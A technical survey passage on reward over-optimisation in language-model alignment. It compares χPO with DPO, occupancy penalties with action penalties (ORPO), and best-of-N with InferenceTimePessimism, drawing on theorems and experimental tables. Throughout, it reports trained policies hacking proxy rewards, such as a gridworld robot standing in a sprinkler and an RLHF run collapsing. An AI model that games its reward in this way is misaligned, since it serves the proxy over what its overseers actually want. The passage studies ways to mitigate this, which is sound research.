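The new term limits increases in probability but has almost no effect on decreases. Suppose β is 0.05 and fitting the comparisons requires a reward gap of 1. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, DPO has to make the chosen one 485 million times as likely as it was under the reference model, while χPO has to make it only 18 times as likely. If the chosen response keeps its reference probability instead, the rejected one's probability must fall to about 2 × 10^(−9) of its reference value under DPO and 6 × 10^(−9) under χPO.

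### What χPO guarantees

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues compares the trained policy π̂ with any other policy π*. Write J for a policy's average true reward, C for the coverage coefficient of π*, and n for the number of comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ A√(C/n) + βC + A²/(βn)

where A = V_max · e^(2R_max) · √ln(|Π|/δ). Here |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and V_max is the largest implied reward gap that any of them assigns to a pair of responses.

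The second term is bias, because a large β holds the policy near π_ref even where π* is better. The third is over-optimisation, which grows as β shrinks. Setting β = A/√(nC) balances the two and leaves a shortfall of order A√(C/n). Developers usually won't know C, but they can set β = A/√n without it. The shortfall is then of order AC/√n, which is worse for poorly covered policies but holds for every π* at once. Since π_ref has a coverage coefficient of 1, χPO can't do much worse than the model it started from.

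The corresponding guarantee for DPO replaces C with the largest coverage coefficient among all the policies that training could choose. Suppose training could choose either a good policy with a coefficient of 4 or a bad one with a coefficient of a million. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coefficient, so DPO's guarantee requires 250,000 times as many as a guarantee that depends only on the good policy. In effect, the data must rule out every bad policy, even those whose responses are very different from any that people compared.

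The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, and that the model can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. V_max can also be very large. If a policy gives a response half the time and π_ref gives it one time in a million, the density ratio is 500,000 and, at β = 0.05, the implied reward is about 25,000. Huang and colleagues note that one could exclude such policies, since the optimal policy never has an implied gap above 2R_max, but checking every pair of responses is impractical, so they clip the loss instead. They also analyse a version with a separate reward model, which removes V_max from the bound by subtracting β · π/(π_ref + ηπ), which never exceeds β/η.

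### How the penalty cancels the error

The earlier guarantee for chi-squared assumed that training maximised the proxy reward minus the penalty. χPO never does this explicitly, so the proof needs one extra step. Any policy with positive probabilities has an implied reward, defined as β f′(u). The policy satisfies the first-order condition for maximising that reward minus β · D_f, and this is sufficient because f is convex. The χPO policy is therefore optimal for its own implied reward under the mixed penalty.

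The rest of the argument is the same as before, except that ε is now the root-mean-square error of the implied reward gaps on responses from π_ref, which is of order A/√n. The trained policy's possible error grows like ε√Ĉ, where Ĉ is its coverage coefficient, but the chi-squared penalty grows like βĈ, so the bound does not depend on Ĉ.

DPO's policy also maximises its own implied reward minus a KL penalty, but that penalty is too small to cancel the error. For the earlier policy that gives a one-in-a-million response half the time, the error can be as large as 5 when ε = 0.01. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty is only 0.31, while the halved chi-squared penalty is 6,250.

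### Two reward functions that the data cannot separate

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. There are only two candidate reward models, and the first is correct.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | First candidate (true) | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| D | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

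The candidates disagree only about B and C. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither response turns up in any comparison. Both candidates then explain the data equally well, and an unlucky tie-break selects the second. No method could know that B is the best response, but a good one should still recognise that A is a safe choice, worth 0.5. These are the policies that result from the wrong candidate when n = 100:

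| β | DPO: A | DPO: C | DPO: true reward | χPO: A | χPO: C | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

At β = 0.05, DPO lowers the probability of both responses in the data and gives nearly all the probability to C, which was not in any comparison. This is an extreme case of preference displacement. χPO instead raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.95.

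The last row is close to DPO's best β for this prompt, and there DPO beats χPO at the same β. A large β can therefore make DPO work well on this prompt, which is why the full proof adds a second one. On the second prompt, A is better than the rest by only 0.075 under both candidates when n = 100. At β = 0.22, DPO responds only weakly to this difference and gives A 58% of the time. Lowering β to 0.02 raises this to 98%, but DPO then gives C almost every time on the first prompt. At β = 0.02, χPO gives A 90% of the time on the second prompt and C only 12% of the time on the first.

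With both prompts, DPO's shortfall in these unlucky cases is at least of order 1/ln n for every β, while χPO's is at most of order 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving 1/ln n requires squaring n, while halving 1/√n requires only four times as many comparisons. However, the proven lower bound on DPO's shortfall is small, about 0.005 for n = 10,000.

### Adding a supervised loss

Another proposed remedy, DPO+SFT, adds a supervised fine-tuning term, α · β · E_ref[ln π(y|x)], which rewards the policy for imitating reference responses. The term comes from the pessimistic problem of finding the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. This problem is hard to solve directly for a language model, so DPO+SFT reverses the order, finding the least favourable reward function first and then the best policy for it. The two orders are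 equivalent if the set of candidate reward functions is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two candidates is also a candidate, but the set of neural networks with a fixed architecture is not convex.

The four-response example has the same gap. Averaging its two candidates would score B and C at 0.5 each, no higher than A, but that average isn't available. The supervised term can't break the tie either, because B and C are equally likely under π_ref, so the two possible policies imitate it equally well for any α. Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO+SFT does not fix over-optimisation.

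Their proof shows that DPO+SFT lacks a general guarantee, but the extra loss may still help in practice, since training a real language model can select from far more than two policies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that adding the supervised loss improved on plain DPO in experiments starting from Alpaca-7B.

### The summarisation experiment

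Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the Reddit summarisation data with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. For 512 prompts, GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the model won, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
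| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO is far less sensitive to a poor choice of β or training length. But the best setting is the same for both methods, and there they differ by 0.7 points, less than either standard error. A developer who already stops DPO at the right time would gain little. χPO also loses 8.5 points between one and four epochs at β = 0.05, so it slows the decline without preventing it.

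As in the earlier comparisons, using the same β for both methods favours χPO, which has the steeper penalty, and χPO did stay closer to π_ref in KL divergence. The experiment tested only two values of β, so it doesn't show how DPO would have done with a larger one. But even with a β ten times larger than χPO's, DPO did worse after four epochs, with a win rate of 38.0% at β = 0.05 against 51.6% for χPO at β = 0.005.

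The penalty in these runs was also not exactly chi-squared. Large density ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used the link u^α + γ ln u, with limits on the exponent. They searched over α = ¼ or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1, while DPO had no equivalent search. They list α as 1.25 or 2 in their settings, which presumably means 1 + α. If so, five of the six χPO results come from u^(1/4). At a log-ratio of 10, u^(1/4) is only about 12, while u is about 22,000.

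On that reading, the experiment is weaker evidence for chi-squared but stronger evidence that the penalty's shape matters. All three runs at β = 0.005 used γ = 0.1. Relative to a response whose probability is unchanged, their link gives a smaller implied reward than DPO's logarithm until the log-ratio reaches about 8.7. These runs therefore penalised modest changes less than DPO did and penalised only large increases more, yet they remained stable where DPO collapsed. But the model was small, and the earlier Pythia experiments found that DPO deteriorates fastest at this size.

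### A test with other models' responses

Barla and colleagues independently compared the methods on larger models and found that χPO beat DPO+SFT but trailed their own method, PEPO. PEPO splits the preference data into separate subsets, trains a DPO-style policy on each, and favours responses to which all of these policies assign high probability. The scores below are win rates against the starting model, judged by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

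| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χPO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO+SFT | 69.7% | 72.4% |

Each method was run with one seed. The scores come from each method's best epoch, so they don't show how χPO performs under longer training. χPO's guarantee requires the responses to come from π_ref, so it doesn't cover training on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. For DPO, when the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing this mismatch by first training π_ref to imitate the chosen responses.

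In a three-response simulation by Barla and colleagues, χPO failed to find the best response when π_ref did not match the data. That response had an average reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for the other two. It made up 93% of the data, so its reward was easy to estimate, but π_ref gave it only once in 4,000 samples. Even with perfectly known rewards and the simulation's β of 0.001, the best policy under the mixed penalty would give this response only 12% of the time, because the penalty treats responses that are rare under π_ref as uncertain. When π_ref matched the data, χPO and PEPO both outperformed DPO.

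### Bad labels and preferences without a reward

People also mislabel comparisons, and a logarithmic loss can heavily penalise a policy for disagreeing with a wrong label. If the policy implies a probability of 0.001 for the recorded choice, the loss on that pair is 6.9, and the loss has no upper limit as the probability falls. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace this loss with the squared difference between the implied probability and the label, which never exceeds 1. They prove that their guarantee still depends on the coverage of only a single policy when some labels are wrong, or when labellers randomly flip their answers for privacy. The work is purely theoretical.

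The problem is harder if no reward function describes people's preferences, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A natural goal is then the *minimax winner*, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of this policy is not enough to find it, because ruling out a stronger opponent also requires data about the opponents. They construct two sets of preferences for which the data cover a minimax winner well, with no density ratio above 2. For any method and any number of comparisons, in at least one of the two cases some opponent beats the method's policy at least 53% of the time on average.

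An iterative version of χPO gets around this under a stronger condition. It first learns a model of the preferences, then repeatedly improves the policy against its current version, applying the mixed penalty in each round. The result is close to a minimax winner if, for every policy, π_ref covers an opponent that is nearly the strongest against that policy. Zhou and colleagues extend this version to corrupted and private labels.

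## Penalising actions or penalising the states they lead to

When an agent acts over many steps, a divergence penalty can compare its policy with the reference policy by the distribution of actions in each state or by the distribution of states visited. The two penalties are identical for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained an insulin controller, penalising only actions never improved on the reference policy. Penalising states and actions together recovered more than 80% of the possible gain, with either KL or chi-squared. No one seems to have published the same comparison for language-model agents.

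### Two distributions for the same policy

A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each state s taking each action a, with later steps counting for less:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(state s and action a at step t)

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. A policy's average reward is the average of the reward under its occupancy distribution μ, so the earlier bounds on reward errors also hold with μ in place of π. An occupancy penalty is the divergence D_f(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) between the policy's occupancy distribution and the reference policy's. An action penalty is the divergence between π and π_ref in each state, averaged over the states the policy visits.

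In single-turn chat, the state is the prompt, and the policy does not affect which prompts arrive. The prompt's probability therefore cancels from the ratio of the two occupancy measures, leaving π/π_ref, so the two penalties agree for every f (Lemma A.6). If each token counts as a step, the two KL penalties still agree up to a constant factor because the text so far records every earlier choice (Lemma A.7), but the two chi-squared penalties do not.

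In most other environments, many sequences of actions lead to the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the proxy reward measures cost, which favours using less insulin. One trained policy's action distribution stays close to the reference policy's, but it tends to give slightly less insulin. Glucose depends on all the earlier doses, so it ends up far outside the healthy range.

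An action penalty takes the current state as given. Once glucose is dangerously high, the penalty compares only the doses the two policies would give at that level, and does not account for how rarely the reference policy would have let glucose get that high.

### Why no action penalty can give the same guarantee

Theorem 5.1 guarantees that true reward rises whenever proxy reward rises by more than a penalty based on occupancy. Theorem A.5 shows that almost no action penalty gives this guarantee. For any continuous f, any increasing function of the average action divergence, and any correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but has lower true reward than π_ref.

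The proof uses four states. In the good state, the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1. In the bad state, the two rewards are reversed. The agent can move from the good state to the bad one but cannot return. In the other two states the rewards agree, and the agent can neither enter nor leave them. With r = 0.5, the agent spends 75% of its time in those two states, which makes the proxy look sound.

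The reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1 − γ at each step and spends 12.5% of its time there. A second policy is twice as likely to leave, so it spends 8.3% of its time in the good state.

| γ | Chance of leaving, per step | Proxy gain | True gain | Action KL | Action χ² | χ² between state occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.083 | −0.083 | 0.00033 | 0.00084 | 0.028 |
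| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.083 | −0.083 | 0.000032 | 0.000083 | 0.028 |

As the horizon grows, the harm stays the same while both action divergences shrink towards zero, so a steeper f doesn't help. Every policy that gains proxy reward here loses an equal amount of true reward, so the policy that maximises the penalised objective also hacks the reward. The occupancy penalty from Theorem 5.1 is 0.866 × √0.028, or about 0.144. This exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083, so training would stay at π_ref.

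The theorem depends on fixing the penalty before choosing the horizon. By the chain rule for KL, the KL divergence between occupancy measures is at most the average action KL divided by 1 − γ. In the example, this bound is about 0.03 in both rows. A developer who scales the KL coefficient with the horizon can therefore limit the shift in occupancy, but limiting KL controls reward errors only if the errors are light-tailed.

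Such a large coefficient would also penalise changes in action that do not affect the states reached. Penalising state occupancy alone avoids this, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that Theorem 5.1 still holds when both rewards depend only on the state.

### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

A policy network outputs the probability of each action, but there is usually no formula for how often the policy will visit a state. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, estimates the ratio of the two occupancy measures with a second network, the discriminator. Each iteration has five steps:

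1. Run the policy and the reference policy to collect equal numbers of trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator d̂(s,a) to minimise E_π[ln(1 + e^(−d̂))] + E_ref[ln(1 + e^(d̂))].
3. Estimate χ² by averaging e^(d̂) − 1 over the policy's own states and actions.
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) · (e^(d̂) − 1) from the proxy reward at each step.
5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

The loss in step 2 is lowest when e^(d̂) = μ_π/μ_ref, so a well-trained discriminator outputs the log of this ratio. The deduction in step 4 comes from differentiating λ√χ², as in the earlier calculation of the marginal penalty. For a KL penalty, the deduction is λd̂.

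The exponential magnifies the discriminator's mistakes. If d̂ is too high by 1, the estimated ratio is 2.7 times too large. Laidlaw and colleagues discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ², and capped the deduction in step 4. Without the cap, numerical errors stopped training, but making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect. The cap also stops the penalty from growing for the most unusual states. In one environment the cap was 0.1, barely above the proxy reward's standard deviation of 0.08.

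### Four environments with many steps

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments: RLHF, the traffic and glucose simulators described earlier, a pandemic simulator, and a small gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but it can also earn a high proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered.

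The table gives the median true reward and standard deviation over five random seeds, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Penalty on | Divergence | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| Actions | χ² | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
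| States | KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| States | χ² | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| States and actions | KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| States and actions | χ² | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| Reference policy | | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
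| Trained on true reward | | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

Every policy trained without a penalty hacked its reward. The next table separates the effect of what the penalty compares (actions or states) from the effect of which divergence it uses.

| Change | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions to states and actions, with KL | +0.08 | +0.47 | +24.5 | +0.53 |
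| Actions to states and actions, with χ² | +0.14 | +1.12 | +27.2 | +2.93 |
| KL to χ², on actions | +0.04 | −0.09 | −1.4 | −0.09 |
| KL to χ², on states and actions | +0.10 | +0.56 | +1.3 | +2.31 |

For glucose, nearly all the improvement comes from comparing occupancy. When the penalty applies to actions, chi-squared has no clear advantage over KL in any of the four environments. Its clearest advantage is in the gridworld, and only when the penalty covers occupancy. The summary table somewhat overstates that advantage, because the full results include higher KL scores of 7.62 on states and 7.32 on states and actions. Using the 7.32 score would reduce chi-squared's advantage on states and actions from 2.31 to 1.85.

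In the pandemic results, by contrast, KL on states did best, although its lead over chi-squared on states (−10.24 against −10.68) is smaller than its standard deviation. Even the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with more than four-fifths for traffic and glucose.

State-only penalties were also less reliable in the traffic environment. The chi-squared penalty on states barely improved on the reference policy. The KL penalty on states had a standard deviation of 22.6 across five runs, which suggests that at least one run hacked the reward.

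These penalties also need a good reference policy. The glucose reference imitates a controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and the gridworld reference is a policy trained on the true reward with 10% random actions added. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that when the reference is poor, a strong penalty keeps the policy close to it, while a weak penalty lets the policy exploit the proxy.

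### The RLHF experiment

In RLHF the two kinds of penalty are the same, so this experiment tests only the choice of divergence function. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. A 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward, and an 8-billion-parameter one stood in for the true reward. GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained policies' responses with the reference policy's.

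| Penalty | True reward | Median win rate | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 52.8% | 52.0% to 54.0% |
| KL | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 51.5% | 11.9% to 53.8% |
| Reference policy | 16.37 | | |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 | | |

The difference of 0.13 in true reward is within the variation between seeds. Chi-squared's advantage was stability, since one KL run hacked the reward so badly that it won only 12% of comparisons. If the two measures cover the same runs, that failure barely affected the 8-billion-parameter model's scores, because a standard deviation of 0.27 is too small for any run to have scored near 9. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this model could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

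There is a further problem with the comparison. For each response with density ratio u, Laidlaw and colleagues added one of these terms directly to the PPO loss:

KL: λ(ln u + 1/u − 1)

Chi-squared: λ(u + 1/u − 2)

The KL term is the K3 estimator, whose gradient in the loss, as Shah and colleagues found, is that of forward KL. The same calculation for the chi-squared term gives

E[(u − 1/u) ∇ln π], with responses drawn from π

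which is the gradient of ½χ² plus forward KL. If the code follows this description, both runs penalised forward KL and only one added a chi-squared term. Forward KL's bounded marginal penalty might explain the failed run. The experiment would still support adding a steep penalty, but it would not show how the usual KL penalty compares.

### Sensitivity to the coefficient

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that chi-squared and occupancy penalties work over a wider range of coefficients. The RLHF results support this for chi-squared. Trained policies beat the reference policy at five of nine coefficients with chi-squared, a hundredfold range from 0.0008 to 0.08, but at only two with KL, 0.025 and 0.08. KL scored best at 0.025, but at the next lower coefficient, 0.008, true reward fell to 12.73. A cautious developer might therefore choose 0.08, where KL scored 16.52, well below chi-squared's best.

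In the gridworld, occupancy penalties using chi-squared gave a higher true reward than the best KL result at every coefficient from 0.0025 to 0.05. Chi-squared had no such advantage in the glucose environment. There, with the penalty on states and actions, each divergence beat the reference policy at three coefficients, covering a fivefold range.

In theory, a very strong penalty returns the policy to the reference. That did not happen for glucose, where the largest chi-squared coefficient gave −113.3 and the second-largest KL coefficient gave −127.3, both far below the reference policy's −72.6. This may be because errors in the discriminator dominate the reward when the coefficient is large.

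Liu and colleagues retrained ORPO in the same environments and got a worse result for the pandemic simulator. True reward there, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy, was −1.04, so the policy hacked the reward. Training the discriminator more thoroughly raised this to 1.18, but lowered true reward from 16.9 to 10.3 in traffic and from 6.3 to 4.0 in the gridworld. A better estimate of occupancy makes the penalty more faithful to the theory but doesn't always raise true reward.

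Estimating the ratio more accurately also takes many more samples. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

### Language-model agents

Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction between actions and occupancy to matter once developers trained language models over multi-turn conversations or with tools. Developers now do this routinely, but there is very little evidence on state-level or trajectory-level penalties. The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, measure how trained agents drift, or limit the size of training updates, but do not test whether an occupancy penalty prevents reward hacking.

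An earlier paper, *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), did put occupancy into the training objective. It replaced DPO's penalty on actions with a KL penalty on occupancy, and defined the state as the full history of the task, including the environment's replies. The probabilities of those replies cancel from the occupancy ratio, leaving a product of action ratios. The resulting loss is a weighted sum of the same action log-ratios that DPO uses, with more weight on early steps.

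This is Lemma A.7 again, and it holds even when the environment's replies are random. For KL, an occupancy penalty on full transcripts therefore differs from an action penalty only in its weighting. A penalty like the one for glucose would need a coarser description of the state, such as the files or database records that an agent leaves behind.

Shi and colleagues compared their method with DPO on shopping, science and household tasks, using two 7-billion-parameter models. When the rejected examples included noisy trajectories, their method scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower in the other two. They trained on expert demonstrations and evaluated with the tasks' own rewards, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a proxy is misleading.

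More recent measurements suggest that small changes in action add up over an agent's trajectory. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working on command-line tasks. Under the original model, the average negative log-likelihood was 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the original model's own, so individual actions still looked ordinary. But over whole successful trajectories, the cumulative log-ratio between the trained and original models was about 228 for the trained agent and 26 for the original.

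These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the log-ratio includes the agent's reasoning text while the first measurement covers only its actions. The 26 is also suspiciously high, since a log-ratio of 26 or more would occur less than once in 100 billion samples if the original model's trajectories came from exactly the distribution used to score them. The sampling settings probably differed from those used for scoring, so 228 is only a rough estimate of the drift.

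Divergence at a single turn also doesn't reliably indicate whether an attempt will succeed. *TurnOPD* (2026) trained agents to imitate a stronger teacher model and measured KL from the teacher at each turn. In a household simulator, successful attempts often had higher KL than failed ones, especially at later turns, but in a search task the failed attempts had higher KL.

Theoretical work has begun to connect the two levels. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bounds how far two policies' occupancy measures can differ within a turn when both start from the same history. *TeamTR* (2026), a method for fine-tuning teams of agents, converts a limit on token-level KL into a limit on the total variation between occupancy measures. A total variation limit would not replace the chi-squared guarantee, because it bounds the effect of reward errors only if their maximum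 size is known.

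## Best-of-N sampling and its chi-squared alternative

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged, but the responses it returns follow a different distribution from π_ref. At N = 1,000, that distribution has a KL divergence from π_ref of about 5.9 and a chi-squared divergence of about 499. If N is too large, best-of-N can over-optimise the proxy reward. InferenceTimePessimism largely avoids this by sampling from the chi-squared-regularised policy. In the published tests, it usually beat best-of-N at a large fixed N when the reward model was small, but had no overall advantage when the reward model was larger.

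### How far best-of-N moves

Let v be a response's rank, meaning the share of π_ref's responses that score no higher than it does. If scores are continuous, v is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under π_ref. The best of N samples has a rank of at most v only if all N samples do, which happens with probability v^N. Differentiating gives the density ratio:

u = N v^(N−1)

No response becomes more than N times as likely as before. Under best-of-N, ln v averages −1/N, and under π_ref, u² averages N²/(2N−1), so

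KL = ln N − (N−1)/N

χ² = N²/(2N−1) − 1 = (N−1)²/(2N−1)

| N | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 29,999 |

For large N, doubling the number of samples adds only 0.69 to KL but doubles chi-squared, so a large increase in sampling can look small under a KL budget. KL can also make best-of-N look more dangerous than it is. The earlier policy, which gives a one-in-a-million piece of nonsense half the time, has a KL divergence of 6.2, close to that of best-of-1,000. But best-of-1,000 returns the nonsense at most once in 1,000 attempts. If the reward model over-scores the nonsense by 10, as before, the average error is 5 for the earlier policy and at most 0.01 for best-of-1,000.

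*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives both formulas and shows that they are only upper bounds when responses can tie or repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely responses, where the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, for any N. It also proves that the KL formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At N = 1,000, the error is below 0.01 if no response has a probability above about 5 × 10⁻⁹. This is plausible for long answers but not for one-word answers.

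### What the theory says about choosing N

Drawing more samples makes it likelier that one of them is good, but also that the reward model badly over-scores one of them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* compares best-of-N with any policy π* that has coverage coefficient C. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

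R_max · C · ln(R_max/ε)/N + ε√N

once N exceeds a multiple of C · ln(R_max/ε). The second term comes from the same Cauchy–Schwarz bound as before, since best-of-N has a coverage coefficient of about N/2.

Suppose R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignore constants and the logarithm. At N = 100, both terms are 0.1. At N = 10,000, the first term is only 0.001, but the second is 1, which is the whole range of rewards.

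With the best choice of N, the bound on best-of-N's shortfall shrinks like ε^(2/3), while the best possible bound shrinks like ε. Reducing the reward model's error tenfold therefore improves best-of-N's bound only 4.6-fold. A better proof could not close this gap, because for every N there is a problem where best-of-N has a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms, even though π_ref covers π* well. There are also problems where the shortfall grows like ε√N, so no guarantee for best-of-N holds as N grows without limit. These are worst cases, and best-of-N may do better with a particular reward model.

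Best-of-N achieves the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, under a stricter coverage condition that limits the largest density ratio of π* to π_ref instead of the average under π*. If π* gives a response 1% of the time and π_ref gives it one time in a million, the largest ratio is 10,000 but the average is about 101. The two are equal when answers are either right or wrong and π* is π_ref restricted to the right ones, because every right answer then has the same density ratio.

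### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N, N controls both how widely the method searches and how far it can move from π_ref. InferenceTimePessimism separates the two by using the coefficient β to set a target policy, so that N affects only how closely the samples approximate it. The target is the halved chi-squared policy from earlier, in which a response's density ratio is (r̂ − c)/β if its score r̂ is above the cut-off c, and zero otherwise.

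The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score them.
2. Estimate the cut-off c from these scores, dropping the lowest ones until all the rest are above it, as in the earlier calculation.
3. Go through a batch of N responses, accepting each with probability (r̂ − c)/(R_max − c), or never if its score is below c.
4. Return the first response accepted. If there is none, return one more sample from π_ref.

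The theory uses a fresh batch in step 3, but the experiments reused the first batch and used best-of-N when nothing was accepted.

For example, with five scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, β = 0.2 and R_max = 1, the first cut-off is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which removes the lowest score. The second is (2.3/5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.325, and all four remaining scores are above it. Their acceptance probabilities are 0.11, 0.26, 0.41 and 0.70. If these were π_ref's only responses, all equally likely, the target policy would return the highest-scoring one 47.5% of the time. Best-of-N would return it almost every time for large N.

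Rejection sampling takes (R_max − c)/β draws on average to accept one, which is at most 1 + R_max/β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the average is at most 21 draws, and the chance of accepting none of 100 draws is below 1%. Increasing N beyond 100 slightly improves the estimate of c but changes little else. With a KL penalty, the same method could take hundreds of millions of draws, because the density ratios can be that large.

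For any fixed β and large enough N, InferenceTimePessimism has the same guarantee as the exact chi-squared policy, up to constants. Its performance can still fall as N grows if a smaller sample beat the guarantee, but not below the guarantee. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithms, InferenceTimePessimism needs about 316 samples for its best guarantee, with a shortfall of about 0.03, compared with 100 samples and a shortfall of about 0.2 for best-of-N.

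### The experiments

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* tested both methods on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. A language model generated about 20,000 responses to each question, and the experiments used smaller samples drawn repeatedly from these. On GSM8K with OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy first rose with N under both methods, then fell under best-of-N and levelled off under InferenceTimePessimism.

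The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to π_ref, with a budget of 8,192 samples. The reward models are in order of size, from 1.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters.

| Model and task | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | InferenceTimePessimism | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| | Best-of-N | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
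| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | InferenceTimePessimism | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 25.4 ± 1.9 | 57.3 ± 1.8 | 53.2 ± 1.8 |
| | Best-of-N | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 22.5 ± 2.1 | 58.3 ± 1.9 | 63.7 ± 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | InferenceTimePessimism | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 46.2 ± 8.4 | 129.6 ± 11.6 | 91.4 ± 9.4 |
| | Best-of-N | −20.1 ± 8.3 | 47.5 ± 9.1 | 133.1 ± 12.2 | 102.1 ± 10.3 |

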